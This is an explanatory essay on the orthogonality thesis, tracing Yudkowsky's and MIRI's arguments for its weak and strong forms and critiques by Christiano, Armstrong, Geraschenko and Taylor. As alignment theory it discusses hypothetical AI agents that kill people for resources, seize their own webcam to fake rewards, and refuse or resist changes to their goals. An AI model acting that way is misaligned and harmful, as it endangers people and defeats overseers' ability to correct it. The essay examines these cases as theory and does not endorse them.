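# Yudkowsky and MIRI on the strong and weak forms of the orthogonality thesis

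## What is the orthogonality thesis, and how did Yudkowsky come to hold it?

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so knowing how intelligent a mind is does not by itself reveal what it wants. The name comes from geometry, where a point can move along one of two perpendicular axes without moving along the other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the name in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), but much of the reasoning comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky later distinguished a weak form of the thesis, that an agent with such a combination is possible, from a strong form, that such an agent need involve no difficulty beyond that of achieving its goal.

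A terminal goal, or final goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Most people want money for what it buys, but they may want their children's happiness terminally. Theorists often represent terminal goals with a utility function, U, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent prefers them. An agent that maximizes expected utility picks the action *a* for which this sum over outcomes *o* is largest:

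Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here P(*o* | *a*) is the agent's estimate of how likely the outcome is if it takes the action. Greater intelligence means better estimates and a wider search through possible actions. In the formula, these improvements don't depend on any particular U.

The usual example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined agent whose only terminal goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. It could kill people without hating them, since human bodies contain atoms it could turn into paperclips and nothing in its utility function counts against doing so.

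Yudkowsky once summarized the thesis for the economist Bryan Caplan by saying that "intelligence can be directed toward any compact goal", that AIs are not automatically nice, and that moral internalism is false. Caplan (2016) agreed about niceness, found the other two statements too full of jargon to judge, and assumed that all three were roughly synonymous, which they are not. The internalism that Yudkowsky rejects is the view that what is right must motivate every mind that understands it. Someone could hold that view and still expect many AIs to behave badly because those AIs did not understand enough about what is right. Yudkowsky started from a similar position in his teens and early twenties.

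### The earlier view

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible, partly so that it could find out what life was for. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that humanity's role was "to become or create our successors" and that his readers might live to see the ultimate ends of existence. He called his philosophy Externalism. In *Re: Subjective Morality*, a post to a transhumanist mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) described the view that morality is a fact about the world, like the mass of a particle, and is probably as strange as quantum physics. He wrote that no human knows what morality requires and that he was building superintelligences to find out.

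Bostrom, who was on the same list, disagreed. He pointed out in December 1998 that some very intelligent humans are very wicked, and that a mind that can recognize good and bad may still lack any motive to act on the difference. He wanted designers to build in strong moral drives. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". Designers would make mistakes in whatever values they chose, and he feared that the mistakes would compound as the AI grew. He thought they should program it to seek correct answers without specifying what those answers were. Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that a superintelligence could work out whatever moral system humans have, but designers would still have to give it "a strong desire to live by this moral system". He was already separating understanding from motivation, a distinction on which the orthogonality thesis depends.

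At this time, Yudkowsky did not hold that a superintelligence would be kind to people, and he told Bostrom that making sure it was would be immoral. He wrote that he could "hope and pray" that the AI's development would converge on the correct answers, and that he might be wrong.

Yudkowsky had an argument for going ahead despite the doubt. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) gave a "moderate probability" to the possibility that life is meaningless, in which case a superintelligence would discover that all goals have zero value and become idle. But he wrote that this possibility cancels out of any decision about where to put one's effort. Let *p* be the probability that life has meaning. The expected value of an action is then *p* times its value if life has meaning, plus (1 − *p*) times zero. The second term is the same for every action, so only the first can affect the choice. On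 this argument, if a superintelligence is the best means of finding the meaning of life, one should build it.

The arithmetic is sound, but Yudkowsky came to see that he had misunderstood the zero. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of several autobiographical essays from September 2008, he wrote that he had treated utility as a kind of substance contained in outcomes. A utility function only records an agent's preferences, and its zero point has no significance, so a world in which every outcome scores 100 drops out of the calculation just as one in which every outcome scores 0 does. He had also assumed, without noticing, that what people mean by "right" is a logic that could compel any mind. That assumption made the absence of a universally binding purpose look like a state in which nothing matters to anyone, though people could still prefer to stay alive without such a purpose.

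Yudkowsky's old view also included a claim about how minds work, which someone could still hold after giving up on objective morality. In *Re: Posthuman mind control*, Yudkowsky (1999) argued that an AI could operate with no initial goals, and that choices change as intelligence grows because they follow from knowledge and learned rules of thumb. He called an absolutely constant goal system "a chimera".

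### How he gave it up

By his own later account, the change took several years. *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008) describes a worry he had in 2000 about Brian Atkins, who was funding MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Atkins would presumably prefer that an AI not kill him even if life were meaningless. Yudkowsky thought he owed Atkins a fallback for that case, so he began to work out how to write a morality into an AI. For a while he treated this as a contingency plan. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008) describes how having that plan let him concede a 10% chance that he was wrong, then 20%, while he kept most of his old strategy.

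Yudkowsky's view changed while he was writing a science fiction story, as he recalls in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008). The plot depended on a physical effect that forced events toward a particular outcome without thinking or evolving. He saw that this effect, human intelligence and natural selection all confine the future to a narrow region of what is possible, and he called the general category an optimization process. Thinking in terms of "goals" had let him imagine a mind weighing its goals and wisely discarding the bad ones. In an optimization process, he could see only a model linking actions to outcomes and a utility function over those outcomes. He concluded that with a suitable utility function, the process would "steer the future anywhere". As recently as 2001, he had been unsure whether a superintelligence could turn its whole future into paperclips. He now judged that his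 own 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and filled the reachable universe with generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

This is a memoir, and Yudkowsky warns that he cannot bear to reread his old writing and is unsure what happened in which year. But the surviving documents support the main points. The cancelling argument appears in 1998, and by December 2004 Yudkowsky (2004) described his belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences as a past mistake.

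### The argument from the space of possible minds

Yudkowsky had published the general case for his new view a few months before the memoirs, in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008). He asks the reader to picture a map of all possible minds. Humans, who share one brain architecture, occupy a tiny dot. "AI" covers nearly everything else, and two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. He therefore calls it a trick question to ask what AIs will do.

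Yudkowsky then considers only minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or less, of which there are roughly two to the power of a trillion. The claim that all minds do X has that many chances to be false, because one exception refutes it, and the claim that some mind does X has as many chances to be true.

The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chances are not independent. "All minds obey the laws of physics" is true however many minds are possible, and none of them can have a contradictory property. Yudkowsky allows for this by limiting his claim to "almost any" logically consistent property. The count still puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims to know something about every mind.

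Yudkowsky (2008) gives a more direct reason in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, starting from the premise that a mind is a physical system. If a mind's assent to an argument consists in a certain transistor putting out +3 volts, an engineer could build a near copy with a trapdoor under the transistor, from which a little gray man climbs at the crucial moment and sets the output to −3 volts. The copy obeys the same physics but does not assent. For any lawful system that responds to an argument in one way, one can specify another lawful system that responds differently. An argument could convince every possible mind only if something stopped the little man, and nothing in the machine does. Yudkowsky concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them.

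He thinks people resist this because they imagine a ghost in the machine. They picture programming as giving instructions to a servant, who might find them unreasonable and refuse them. But the code is the AI, so there is no servant inside to read it. Programmers could write an AI that reviews its own code, but the reviewing would also be done by code they had written. Yudkowsky therefore rejects the hope that an AI free of human constraint would become virtuous by itself. He lists himself, as of 1996, among the people who had held that hope.

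### Why he does not conclude that morality is arbitrary

In his summer 2008 posts on metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true), Yudkowsky argued that "right" names a particular standard, a complicated one that humans care about and cannot fully spell out. On this account, the question of whether an act meets the standard has an answer, and it is separate from the question of whether a given mind cares about the standard. So even if no moral argument can move every mind, it does not follow that morality is a matter of taste.

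Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with his August 2008 parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, about a species devoted to building correct heaps of pebbles. The Pebblesorters accept a heap of 7 and reject a heap of 8, but they fight over larger heaps because they have never managed to state the rule. An ancient leader proclaimed a heap of 91 correct, and his followers copied it for centuries before their descendants scattered the heaps in regret. A human reader soon sees that "correct" means "prime". Since 91 is 7 times 13, the leader was wrong, and no change of opinion could have made him right. The reader now understands correctness better than any Pebblesorter but feels no urge to build prime heaps.

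A superintelligence could likewise predict every human moral verdict and be indifferent to all of them. The Pebblesorters' own AI would see at once that correct heaps are prime-numbered, but this would help them only if they had also made it want correct heaps. The parable is a weak argument against moral realism, since a realist will say that human morality, unlike pebble-sorting, tracks reasons that bind everyone. But it does show that someone can believe moral questions have right answers without believing that every mind must act on them.

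### The same argument applied to logic

An obvious objection is that the argument proves too much. For every system that accepts that 2 + 2 = 4, an engineer can specify one that rejects it. If the possibility of a mind that disagrees discredits moral truths, it should discredit arithmetic too.

Yudkowsky accepts the parallel and denies that it discredits either. In his example from *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, someone has drawn four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A reasoner who uses Laplace's Rule of Succession (add one to the count of reds and two to the count of draws) gives the next ball a 5/7 chance of being red. Another reasoner, certain that the barrel began with six red balls and six white and that nobody puts drawn balls back, follows the laws of probability just as strictly and correctly arrives at 2/7. The two differ in their priors, the beliefs they held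 before the first draw. Some philosophers conclude that probabilistic reasoning is arbitrary, since it cannot force agreement from every starting point. Yudkowsky replies that they are imagining an ideal student who begins with no assumptions but whom a good argument must still persuade. He says that a mind stripped of every assumption would be a rock. He concludes that validity and objectivity cannot consist in persuading all physically possible minds.

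That seems right, but if we can't expect every mind to accept arithmetic, then the existence of some mind that rejects morality shows very little. An opponent can grant that broken minds may reject anything and still maintain that every highly intelligent mind will accept moral truths, just as it will accept arithmetic. The gray man example doesn't refute this view, because the gray man may be part of what breaks the mind.

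To answer it, Yudkowsky needs a difference between the two cases, and *My Naturalistic Awakening* offers the best candidate. An agent that gets its sums wrong will make bad predictions and its plans will fail, but one that scores outcomes by the number of paperclips can predict and plan as well as any other. In the formula, the arithmetical error damages P, while the unusual goal changes only U. This assumes that a mind can keep its goals apart from its reasoning, which Yudkowsky had denied in February 1999. But such minds are possible as long as some workable design keeps the two apart, even if many others do not.

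### Bostrom names the thesis

By 2012 Bostrom and Yudkowsky agreed on the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom begins *The Superintelligent Will* with the same picture of human minds as a small cluster in a much larger space, and quotes Yudkowsky on the habit of reading human motives into alien minds. He then states the thesis that an agent's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently, so that almost any level of intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or less any ...".

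He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complex motives, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom also assumes less about moral philosophy than Yudkowsky did in his summary for Caplan. The thesis fits well with David Hume's doctrine that beliefs alone cannot motivate action, but Bostrom does not rely on that doctrine. He grants that there might be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. The thesis could still be true, because an agent could be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty full understanding requires.

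The words "in principle" also limit the claim to what is logically possible, as Bostrom explains in a footnote. The claim doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, even for someone who already knew how to build the superintelligence.

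## What do the weak and strong forms each say?

The two forms come from *Orthogonality Thesis*, which Yudkowsky wrote for the online encyclopedia Arbital. The Alignment Forum now hosts the text. It begins with the general claim that "there can exist arbitrarily intelligent agents pursuing any kind of goal". Yudkowsky means this as a claim about which minds are possible, so its truth doesn't depend on what AI developers want to build.

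### The weak form

Yudkowsky uses paperclips as his example. Since making paperclips is a tractable goal, he writes, "somewhere in the design space is an agent that optimizes that goal". A goal is tractable if a feasible amount of computation is enough to find effective ways of pursuing it. The weak form would be true even if only one possible mind design produced a capable paperclip maximizer and nobody ever found that design.

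The word "optimizes" also matters, because the agent has to be good at getting paperclips, not merely want them. The older copy of the entry, Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, has an unfinished section on objections in which Yudkowsky mentions an "ultraweak" version without this requirement. He imagines a skeptic who compares wanting paperclips to getting arithmetic wrong. The skeptic grants that some possible minds do each, but expects them to be feeble, hard to specify or unlikely ever to exist. Yudkowsky doesn't define the ultraweak version, but it appears to be what this skeptic grants, that some possible mind wants paperclips. A mind that wanted paperclips but could not plan an hour ahead would be enough to make it true.

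### The strong form

The strong form adds that a capable paperclip maximizer need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient", or have odd defects in its ability to reflect on itself. Yudkowsky summarizes this as "the agent is as tractable as the goal". The weak form would still be true if the only capable paperclip maximizers were minds that had to deceive themselves, needed elaborate machinery to stop them from doubting their goal, or used a thousand times as much computation as other minds to get the same results.

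He also puts the point in terms of a utility function, U. If the strong form is true, an agent that steers toward outcomes with high scores on U need face no difficulty in its thinking except working out which policies lead to those outcomes.

To show what this means, Yudkowsky imagines an alien who credibly offers people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. One agent wants money and accepts the offer. Another has no offer and wants paperclips for their own sake. Both have to estimate how many paperclips a given policy would produce and search for a policy with a high estimate. Suppose each is considering three policies. The numbers are only illustrative.

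| Policy | Expected paperclips | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Bend wire by hand without stopping to eat, until collapse | 20,000 | $20 billion |
| Buy a factory and run it | 500 million | $500 trillion |
| Research better machines first, with a 30% chance of 4 billion paperclips and a 70% chance of none | 1.2 billion | $1.2 quadrillion |

The paid agent ranks the policies by payment and the unpaid agent ranks them by paperclips. Since the payment is a million dollars per paperclip, the rankings are the same, and both agents choose research and reject the first policy. Yudkowsky notes that people who accepted the offer would not forget to harvest and eat food, and an agent that simply wanted paperclips would have the same reason to keep itself running.

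The rankings match only if the paid agent values every dollar equally. An agent who cared little about money beyond the first trillion dollars might prefer the factory's safe return to the research gamble. But this difference in what the agents want doesn't make a policy's consequences harder for either of them to work out, and the strong form is about that difficulty.

In *Orthogonality*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI give a similar example. Someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family doesn't quit on realizing that cubes are boring. Another mind, with no family to feed, could act directly on the same calculations about how to make cubes. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that pursuing a goal for its own sake is "almost never that much harder" than pursuing it as a means to something else.

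This is slightly more cautious than "no added difficulty", as is the title of a companion Arbital entry, *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*. The entry allows that an agent devoted to flourishing lives might need 5% more computation than one that hoards resources, because it would have to check, for example, that none of the programs it ran were sentient. This is compatible with the strong form, because an agent that aliens paid to promote flourishing would have to make the same checks and so would need the extra computation even if it didn't value flourishing for its own sake.

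### What would refute the strong form

The strong form is false if an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has to be less capable than one that makes them for pay. In Yudkowsky's example of how this could happen, any sufficiently intelligent mind that examined its own goals would see that paperclips are pointless and stop wanting them. A paperclip maximizer could then exist only if it had a blind spot, which would limit its intelligence. A superintelligence working for pay would need no blind spot, because it could agree that paperclips are pointless and still make them for the payment.

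The weak form might survive such a discovery, because a paperclip maximizer with a blind spot could still be far more intelligent than any human. But if the blind spot capped its intelligence, Yudkowsky's opening claim about arbitrarily intelligent agents would also be false. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano also had different ideas of how small a loss of efficiency would count.

The example of the three policies can't rule out a blind spot, because it compares how two agents choose actions when their goals are fixed. An opponent can accept the whole example and still deny that the unpaid agent's goal would stay fixed.

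### Which goals the thesis excludes

Yudkowsky excludes from the thesis goals that are too hard for anyone to achieve. His example is an agent that wants the SHA512 output for the quantum state of the universe to equal zero as often as possible. SHA512 is a function that turns any data into a string of 512 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find data that will produce a chosen string. The agent would have no idea what to do, and neither would people if aliens paid them to try. He also excludes contradictory goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. These exclusions seem fair. If nobody could achieve a goal for any payment, an agent's failure to achieve it isn't evidence about whether minds can want strange things.

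He also excludes goals that dictate the agent's reasons, such as making paperclips "for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips". An agent that valued paperclips would fail at this goal no matter how many it made. The revision history of the entry by Morpheus, Yudkowsky and Bensinger shows that earlier wording excluded any goal that referred to itself or to decision algorithms. The current wording excludes only goals that single out particular methods of optimization.

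A defender could abuse the tractability condition by declaring paperclips an intractable goal if it turned out that no intelligent mind could keep wanting them. No evidence could then count against the thesis. Yudkowsky rules this out by limiting tractability to the search for outward actions that achieve the goal. An agent might also ask how to make sure it keeps pursuing U, or what kind of successor would want U. If those questions proved especially hard for every goal except being nice to all sapient life, he would count that against the thesis, which he wants to be "empirically-true-in-practice" and not true by definition.

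One commenter on Arbital suspected that the thesis was empty. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no utility function can represent its preferences, because U(A) would have to be greater than itself. Defenders of the thesis had told the commenter that such preferences don't count as goals. But if theorists exclude goals whenever they find a new restriction, the thesis will eventually mean only that powerful minds can have whatever goals powerful minds can have. A reply on the same page pointed out that a friendly AI and a paperclip maximizer can both exist without circular preferences, so the arguments that rely on the thesis are unaffected. That answers the example but not the general worry. Yudkowsky's rule about keeping a goal is a better answer, because it treats a newly discovered restriction on what intelligent minds can stably want as evidence against the thesis, rather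 than as a reason to exclude more goals.

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong restricts the thesis differently in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goals, provided the goals are of feasible complexity and do not intrinsically refer to the agent's own intelligence. The first condition excludes a goal that would take five planets' worth of material to describe. The second excludes goals such as being much less efficient, an exception Bostrom had also allowed.

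Armstrong's feasible complexity is about how hard a goal is to describe and check, whereas Yudkowsky's tractability is about how hard it is to achieve. Armstrong therefore accepts logically impossible goals, such as disproving modus ponens (the rule that lets one infer Q from P and "if P then Q") within classical logic. An intelligent agent with this goal would soon see that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted. Armstrong and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to, because Armstrong is asking which goals an intelligent agent can have and Yudkowsky is asking which it can pursue effectively. Armstrong's thesis is closer to the weak form, since he makes no comparison with an agent that works for pay. For AIs that people could build, he defends only the weaker claim that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint" on final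 goals.

### Why AIXI-tl is not a counterexample

AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. It considers every computer program that might describe how its actions lead to its sensory inputs and rewards, then acts to maximize the reward it expects. This takes infinite computing power. A finite variant, AIXI-tl, considers only programs shorter than *l* bits that run in less than time *t*.

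It would be hard to make AIXI-tl want to fill the world with diamonds, and Yudkowsky's thesis has to allow for the reasons why. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an agent with a webcam and a collection of programs that each predict the webcam's data. A successful program may contain a detailed model of the world, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in that model. Designers could reward the agent for seeing pictures of diamonds, but it might then take control of its webcam and show itself pictures.

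Armstrong overlooked this in an earlier draft, also called *General purpose intelligence*, in which he wrote that AIXI works with any utility function. After a reader corrected him, he described it in the published paper as a maximizer of reward signals. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, have since extended AIXI so that it can maximize any continuous utility function over the agent's history of actions and perceptions, instead of reward. Continuity means, roughly, that events late enough in a history can change its score only slightly. Without it there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/*t* for first acting at time *t*, it always does better by waiting one more step. The extension doesn't solve the webcam problem, because a history of actions and perceptions contains evidence of diamonds but not the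 diamonds themselves.

None of this refutes the thesis, which requires only that at least one possible agent have the goal. Refuting it for diamonds would take a proof that every design fails, and some humans already want real diamonds, not just pictures of them. But the case limits how far AIXI supports the thesis. According to Arbital, specifying a program that would maximize diamonds is still an open problem, even assuming unlimited computing power.

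### Inevitablism and the two propositions

Yudkowsky contrasts the thesis with inevitablism, the view that sufficiently intelligent agents end up with certain goals however people build them. One inevitablist might say that every AI will come to pursue only its own survival. Another might say that an AI built to make paperclips would think about its goal, reject it as stupid and decide to value all sapient life. The weak form is enough to contradict both claims, since both are about all intelligent agents.

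Someone can reject orthogonality without being an inevitablist. In his draft, Armstrong distinguishes convergence from incompleteness. Convergence is the claim that every superintelligence humans design would have one of a few goals, while incompleteness is the claim that there are some goals none of them could have. Incompleteness contradicts his thesis about the AIs people could build, but those AIs might still be able to have a vast range of goals.

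*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts the weak form but attacks the strong one. It grants that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible but predicts that it would lose to agents that value intelligence itself. One reason it gives is that the maximizer would have to keep translating "paperclip" into new terms as its understanding of physics changed. This doesn't threaten the strong form, because an agent that aliens paid to make paperclips would also have to keep track of what counted as one. The strong form also compares two agents pursuing the same goal, so it could be true even if agents with some other goal won the competition. The essay makes a more serious objection when it argues that the maximizer would have to go on wanting paperclips after learning that it wanted them only because of an accident of training, and would have to resist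 changes to its own motives that would make it more adaptable. A paid agent would have neither problem, so if these problems made the maximizer less capable, the strong form would be false.

Yudkowsky discusses orthogonality because two propositions about AI policy depend on it. One is that people can build a nice AI. The other is that they can botch the attempt, and that a botched AI will not decide to be nice by itself. If every AI came to care only about its own survival, the first proposition would be false, and if every AI came to value all sapient life, the second would be. The thesis can't establish either proposition alone, because it is only about which AIs can exist, not which ones people can build. Draft notes at the end of the Arbital entry name one of the extra premises, "value loadability", which is that at least one feasible method of building advanced agents lets the builders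 choose the goal.

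## Do the arguments establish the strong form?

Yudkowsky gives five main arguments for the thesis in the Arbital entry, roughly in order of how strong a version they support. The skeptic in his draft notes, who compares wanting paperclips to getting arithmetic wrong, suggests a test for these arguments. An argument that works equally well for minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5 can't show that a mind that wants paperclips would be any good at getting them.

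### The size of design space

The argument from the number of possible minds fails this test because a space large enough to contain minds that want paperclips also contains minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. Yudkowsky concedes that, for a skeptic, the argument supports at best the ultraweak version, which allows the mind to be feeble.

Anton Geraschenko (2016), the commenter who raised the problem of circular preferences, thought the arguments for the thesis were mostly of this kind. He compared them to claiming that some integer must have two different prime factorizations because there are so many integers, when a theorem rules this out. He wrote that design space is likewise "vast, but not arbitrary", and he expected that some theorem could show that great cognitive power restricts an agent's goals.

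Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant the argument from size to be conclusive on its own. He meant it to correct people who ask what AIs will want, as if AIs were a single new species. He thought his later arguments, from reflective stability onward, could not be used equally well to defend circular preferences. Geraschenko accepted the correction but pointed out that inevitablism is not the only alternative to orthogonality.

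### Hume's separation of "is" from "ought"

David Hume argued that nobody can derive an "ought" from facts alone. Yudkowsky needs only a weaker claim, that a mind can settle questions of fact without considering any "oughts". Such questions include whether it is sunny outside and how many paperclips a policy would produce. An agent that ranks policies by paperclips can therefore answer the paperclip question as well as an agent that ranks them by how good they are.

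Some versions of this argument fail the test. One, like the story of the little gray man, relies only on the fact that a mind with different internal causes could reach a different judgment, but such a mind could equally judge that 2 + 2 = 5.

Yudkowsky's better version of the argument is that the physical world contains no preference ordering for an agent to get wrong, so a designer can change how an agent ranks its actions without changing how it predicts quarks. A designer could not change the agent's arithmetic without affecting those predictions. This version supports the weak form and partly supports the strong one.

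This argument leaves a gap, which Yudkowsky notes in an unfinished passage. An efficient agent has to choose which experiments to run and which questions to use its computing power on. Facts alone don't determine those choices, so the agent needs some way to rank its options even to decide what to think about. An agent with unlimited computing power could avoid the problem by considering everything, but any real agent will have limits. Yudkowsky turns to instrumental convergence to fill the gap.

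### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different terminal goals to find the same means useful. Someone might object that a paperclip maximizer would lack curiosity, never study electromagnetism, and so fall behind more inquisitive minds. Yudkowsky answers that the objector is claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the agent does. If studying electromagnetism would lead to more paperclips, an agent at least as good at planning as the objector would see this and study it, even if it didn't value science for its own sake.

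This argument passes the test, since we have no comparable reason to expect agents who believe 2 + 2 = 5 to do equally good science. It also supports the strong form directly, because its conclusion is that the unusual goal does not hinder the agent's daily work.

Working out the value of each investigation does take effort, though. People follow their curiosity without calculating what they will gain, and an agent with limited computing power might do better with a similar drive than by working out how each inquiry would lead to more paperclips. But this wouldn't make the strong form false, because an agent that wanted only money and made paperclips for pay would have the same calculations to do. Either agent could also give itself a habit of curiosity if the habit served its goal. The argument doesn't address whether the agent's goal would survive such changes.

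### Gandhi and the murder pill

Yudkowsky's argument about reflective stability addresses that question. In his example, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. If Gandhi knows what the pill does, he will refuse it, because he expects that taking it would lead to murders and he now thinks murder is bad. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer would refuse to turn itself into a protector of sapient life, because it judges the change by the number of paperclips and its future self would make fewer.

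A critic might try to use the same reasoning to defend false beliefs. Someone who thinks the sky is green won't want to start believing it is blue, because they think that belief is false. Yudkowsky answers that an agent which thinks the sky is very probably green, but might be blue, has a reason to check a sensor and believe what it shows. A paperclip maximizer has no similar reason to let a sensor reading decide whether it keeps wanting paperclips, since it wouldn't expect doing so to produce more of them.

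The Gandhi argument applies only to changes that an agent understands and can refuse. An agent that rewrites large parts of its own code may not be able to tell which changes would alter its goals. In the last of his Arbital comments, Geraschenko added that trying to keep a goal is different from being able to become arbitrarily powerful while keeping it. The agent with circular preferences among A, B and C, for example, would pay a little to swap C for B, pay again to swap B for A, and pay a third time to get C back. It might protect these preferences from change and so remain easy to exploit forever. Nobody has found a comparable flaw in wanting paperclips, but the Gandhi argument doesn't rule one out.

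### Formal agents

Yudkowsky's last argument is that researchers can write down formulas for agents that pursue whatever utility function the researchers choose. Orthogonality is plainly true of these agents. The argument passes the test because no one has a design that lets the builder choose what the agent thinks 2 + 2 equals and otherwise works well. It also refutes any inevitablism that covers all possible minds.

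But these agents have unlimited computing power and are larger than their environments. The simplest ones also can't modify themselves, although they can build other agents. With only these agents as evidence, we couldn't rule out that self-reflection pushes every mind toward certain goals.

To deal with this, Yudkowsky points to work on tiling agents, which are designed to approve successors that share their goals, so that the same goal repeats like a pattern of tiles. By early 2017, he writes, this work had produced descriptions of agents that reason about themselves, keep their goals and handle uncertainty about logic. The agents' computing time grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the propositions they considered. If a proposition of size n took exactly 2^(2ⁿ) steps, one of size 5 would take about 4 billion steps, and one of size 10 would take a 309-digit number of steps.

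Yudkowsky argues that these results shift the burden of proof to anyone who thinks that all AIs will come to value sapient life. They must now claim that researchers can find efficient versions of these designs for protecting sapient life but not for making paperclips. This is a good reply to people who hold that view, but it is weaker against someone who suspects that the efficient versions will favor some goals over others but doesn't know which goals.

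None of the five arguments shows that the strong form holds for agents that have limited computing power and can change themselves. The arguments from design space and from Hume don't address either condition. Instrumental convergence applies to agents with limited computing power but takes their goals as fixed, and the Gandhi argument applies to self-modifying agents only as far as they foresee the effects of their changes. The work on tiling agents is meant to address both conditions, but in 2017 the designs were still far too slow to build.

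### Christiano's doubts about efficiency

Readers of the Arbital entry could vote on how likely the thesis was, and Yudkowsky had put it at 99%. Christiano (2015) was surprised by the voters' confidence. He asked whether "arbitrarily powerful" covered a crude search running on enormous computers, or whether the agent also had to be highly efficient. He wrote that 99% "seems clearly crazy" if the agent had to be efficient.

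Yudkowsky suggested that the thesis is true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as technologically advanced. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, on which the maximizer's relative efficiency approaches 100% as agents become more sophisticated. An agent that always wasted 5% of its effort would meet Yudkowsky's standard but not Christiano's. The strong form as stated on Arbital, which allows no extra difficulty, sounds closer to Christiano's standard. Christiano thought 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high even if 50% efficiency were enough, though in that case he would call the thesis "very likely". Yudkowsky answered that he had not said 99% lightly.

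In the Arbital comments, Christiano described three ways in which the thesis might fail:

- A powerful agent may contain many internal processes, some of which come to work for their own spread instead of the agent's goal. An agent with a fixed goal would have to keep suppressing them. An agent that simply wanted to expand its influence could let its character drift with competitive pressures and save the effort.
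- Some useful algorithms may be built to optimize what an agent senses. Redirecting them toward the outside world might use up a constant fraction of its resources.
- There may be no such thing as general-purpose behavior that an agent can point at any goal. If its parts have to carry information about the goal, complex goals will cost more to pursue than simple ones.

All three possibilities would count against the thesis on the standard Yudkowsky proposed to Christiano, which compares the paperclip maximizer with every other agent. The strong form compares it with an agent that makes paperclips for pay. The third possibility is less threatening to that form, because an agent that aliens paid to pursue a complex goal would also have to communicate the goal to its parts. The first two are more serious. An agent that wanted resources, and made paperclips in exchange for them, might not need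 to suppress processes that also sought resources. An agent that wanted a certain sensory signal, and received it as payment, would not need to redirect its algorithms.

Christiano wrote that most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news, because "human values" seemed much more likely than paperclips to be the goal that capable agents couldn't have. Human values are complicated and mostly concern the outside world, so the second and third possibilities would both make capable agents less likely to have them.

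Yudkowsky asked whether an agent with human values that was 95% efficient would be at much of a disadvantage. Christiano answered with a toy model in which two projects compete and the more productive one takes over the world. Each project's productivity varies randomly with a log-normal distribution, and a typical variation is a factor of two. Let Φ(*z*) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. A project with a 5% handicap then comes out ahead with probability

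Φ( ln 0.95 / (√2 × ln 2) ) ≈ Φ(−0.05) ≈ 48%

The handicap matters little here because luck has a much larger effect. Christiano noted that the handicap would matter more if the luck averaged out over time. If the projects' productivity were averaged over 100 independent periods, for instance, the same calculation would give the handicapped project about a 30% chance. Considering his other views, he guessed that the overall loss might be tenths of a percent, which he called "regrettable but far from catastrophic".

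He didn't think a 5% loss mattered much. He was more worried that people would estimate an approach to be 10% as effective as another when it was 0.0001% as effective, and this was one reason he preferred the stricter standard. He said he would not be especially confident in the thesis even if he had no counterexamples in mind, because "we really don't know what's going on here". The only argument he found robust was the one from agents with unlimited computing power, which is not about efficiency.

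### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Christiano's doubts concern what an agent loses by keeping its goal. In 2024 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, questioned whether a goal can stay the same while an agent's understanding improves. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* builds on her view, which she calls the obliqueness thesis and which holds that goals and intelligence are neither independent nor bound to converge on one outcome. According to this thesis, parts of what we call an agent's values depend on its concepts, its language and its picture of itself, and shift as these improve, so the agent doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with learning and values that learning doesn't affect.

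In one example of the difficulty, Geraschenko asked whether a powerful agent could have the goal of maximizing phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things give off. An agent with this goal would eventually learn that phlogiston doesn't exist. It might then decide that it had wanted fire all along, or a certain chemical reaction, or that there was nothing left to want. The original goal doesn't determine which. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't think the answer was different for phlogiston than for paperclips, and referred Geraschenko to Arbital's discussion of how an AI might cope when its understanding of physics turns out to be wrong.

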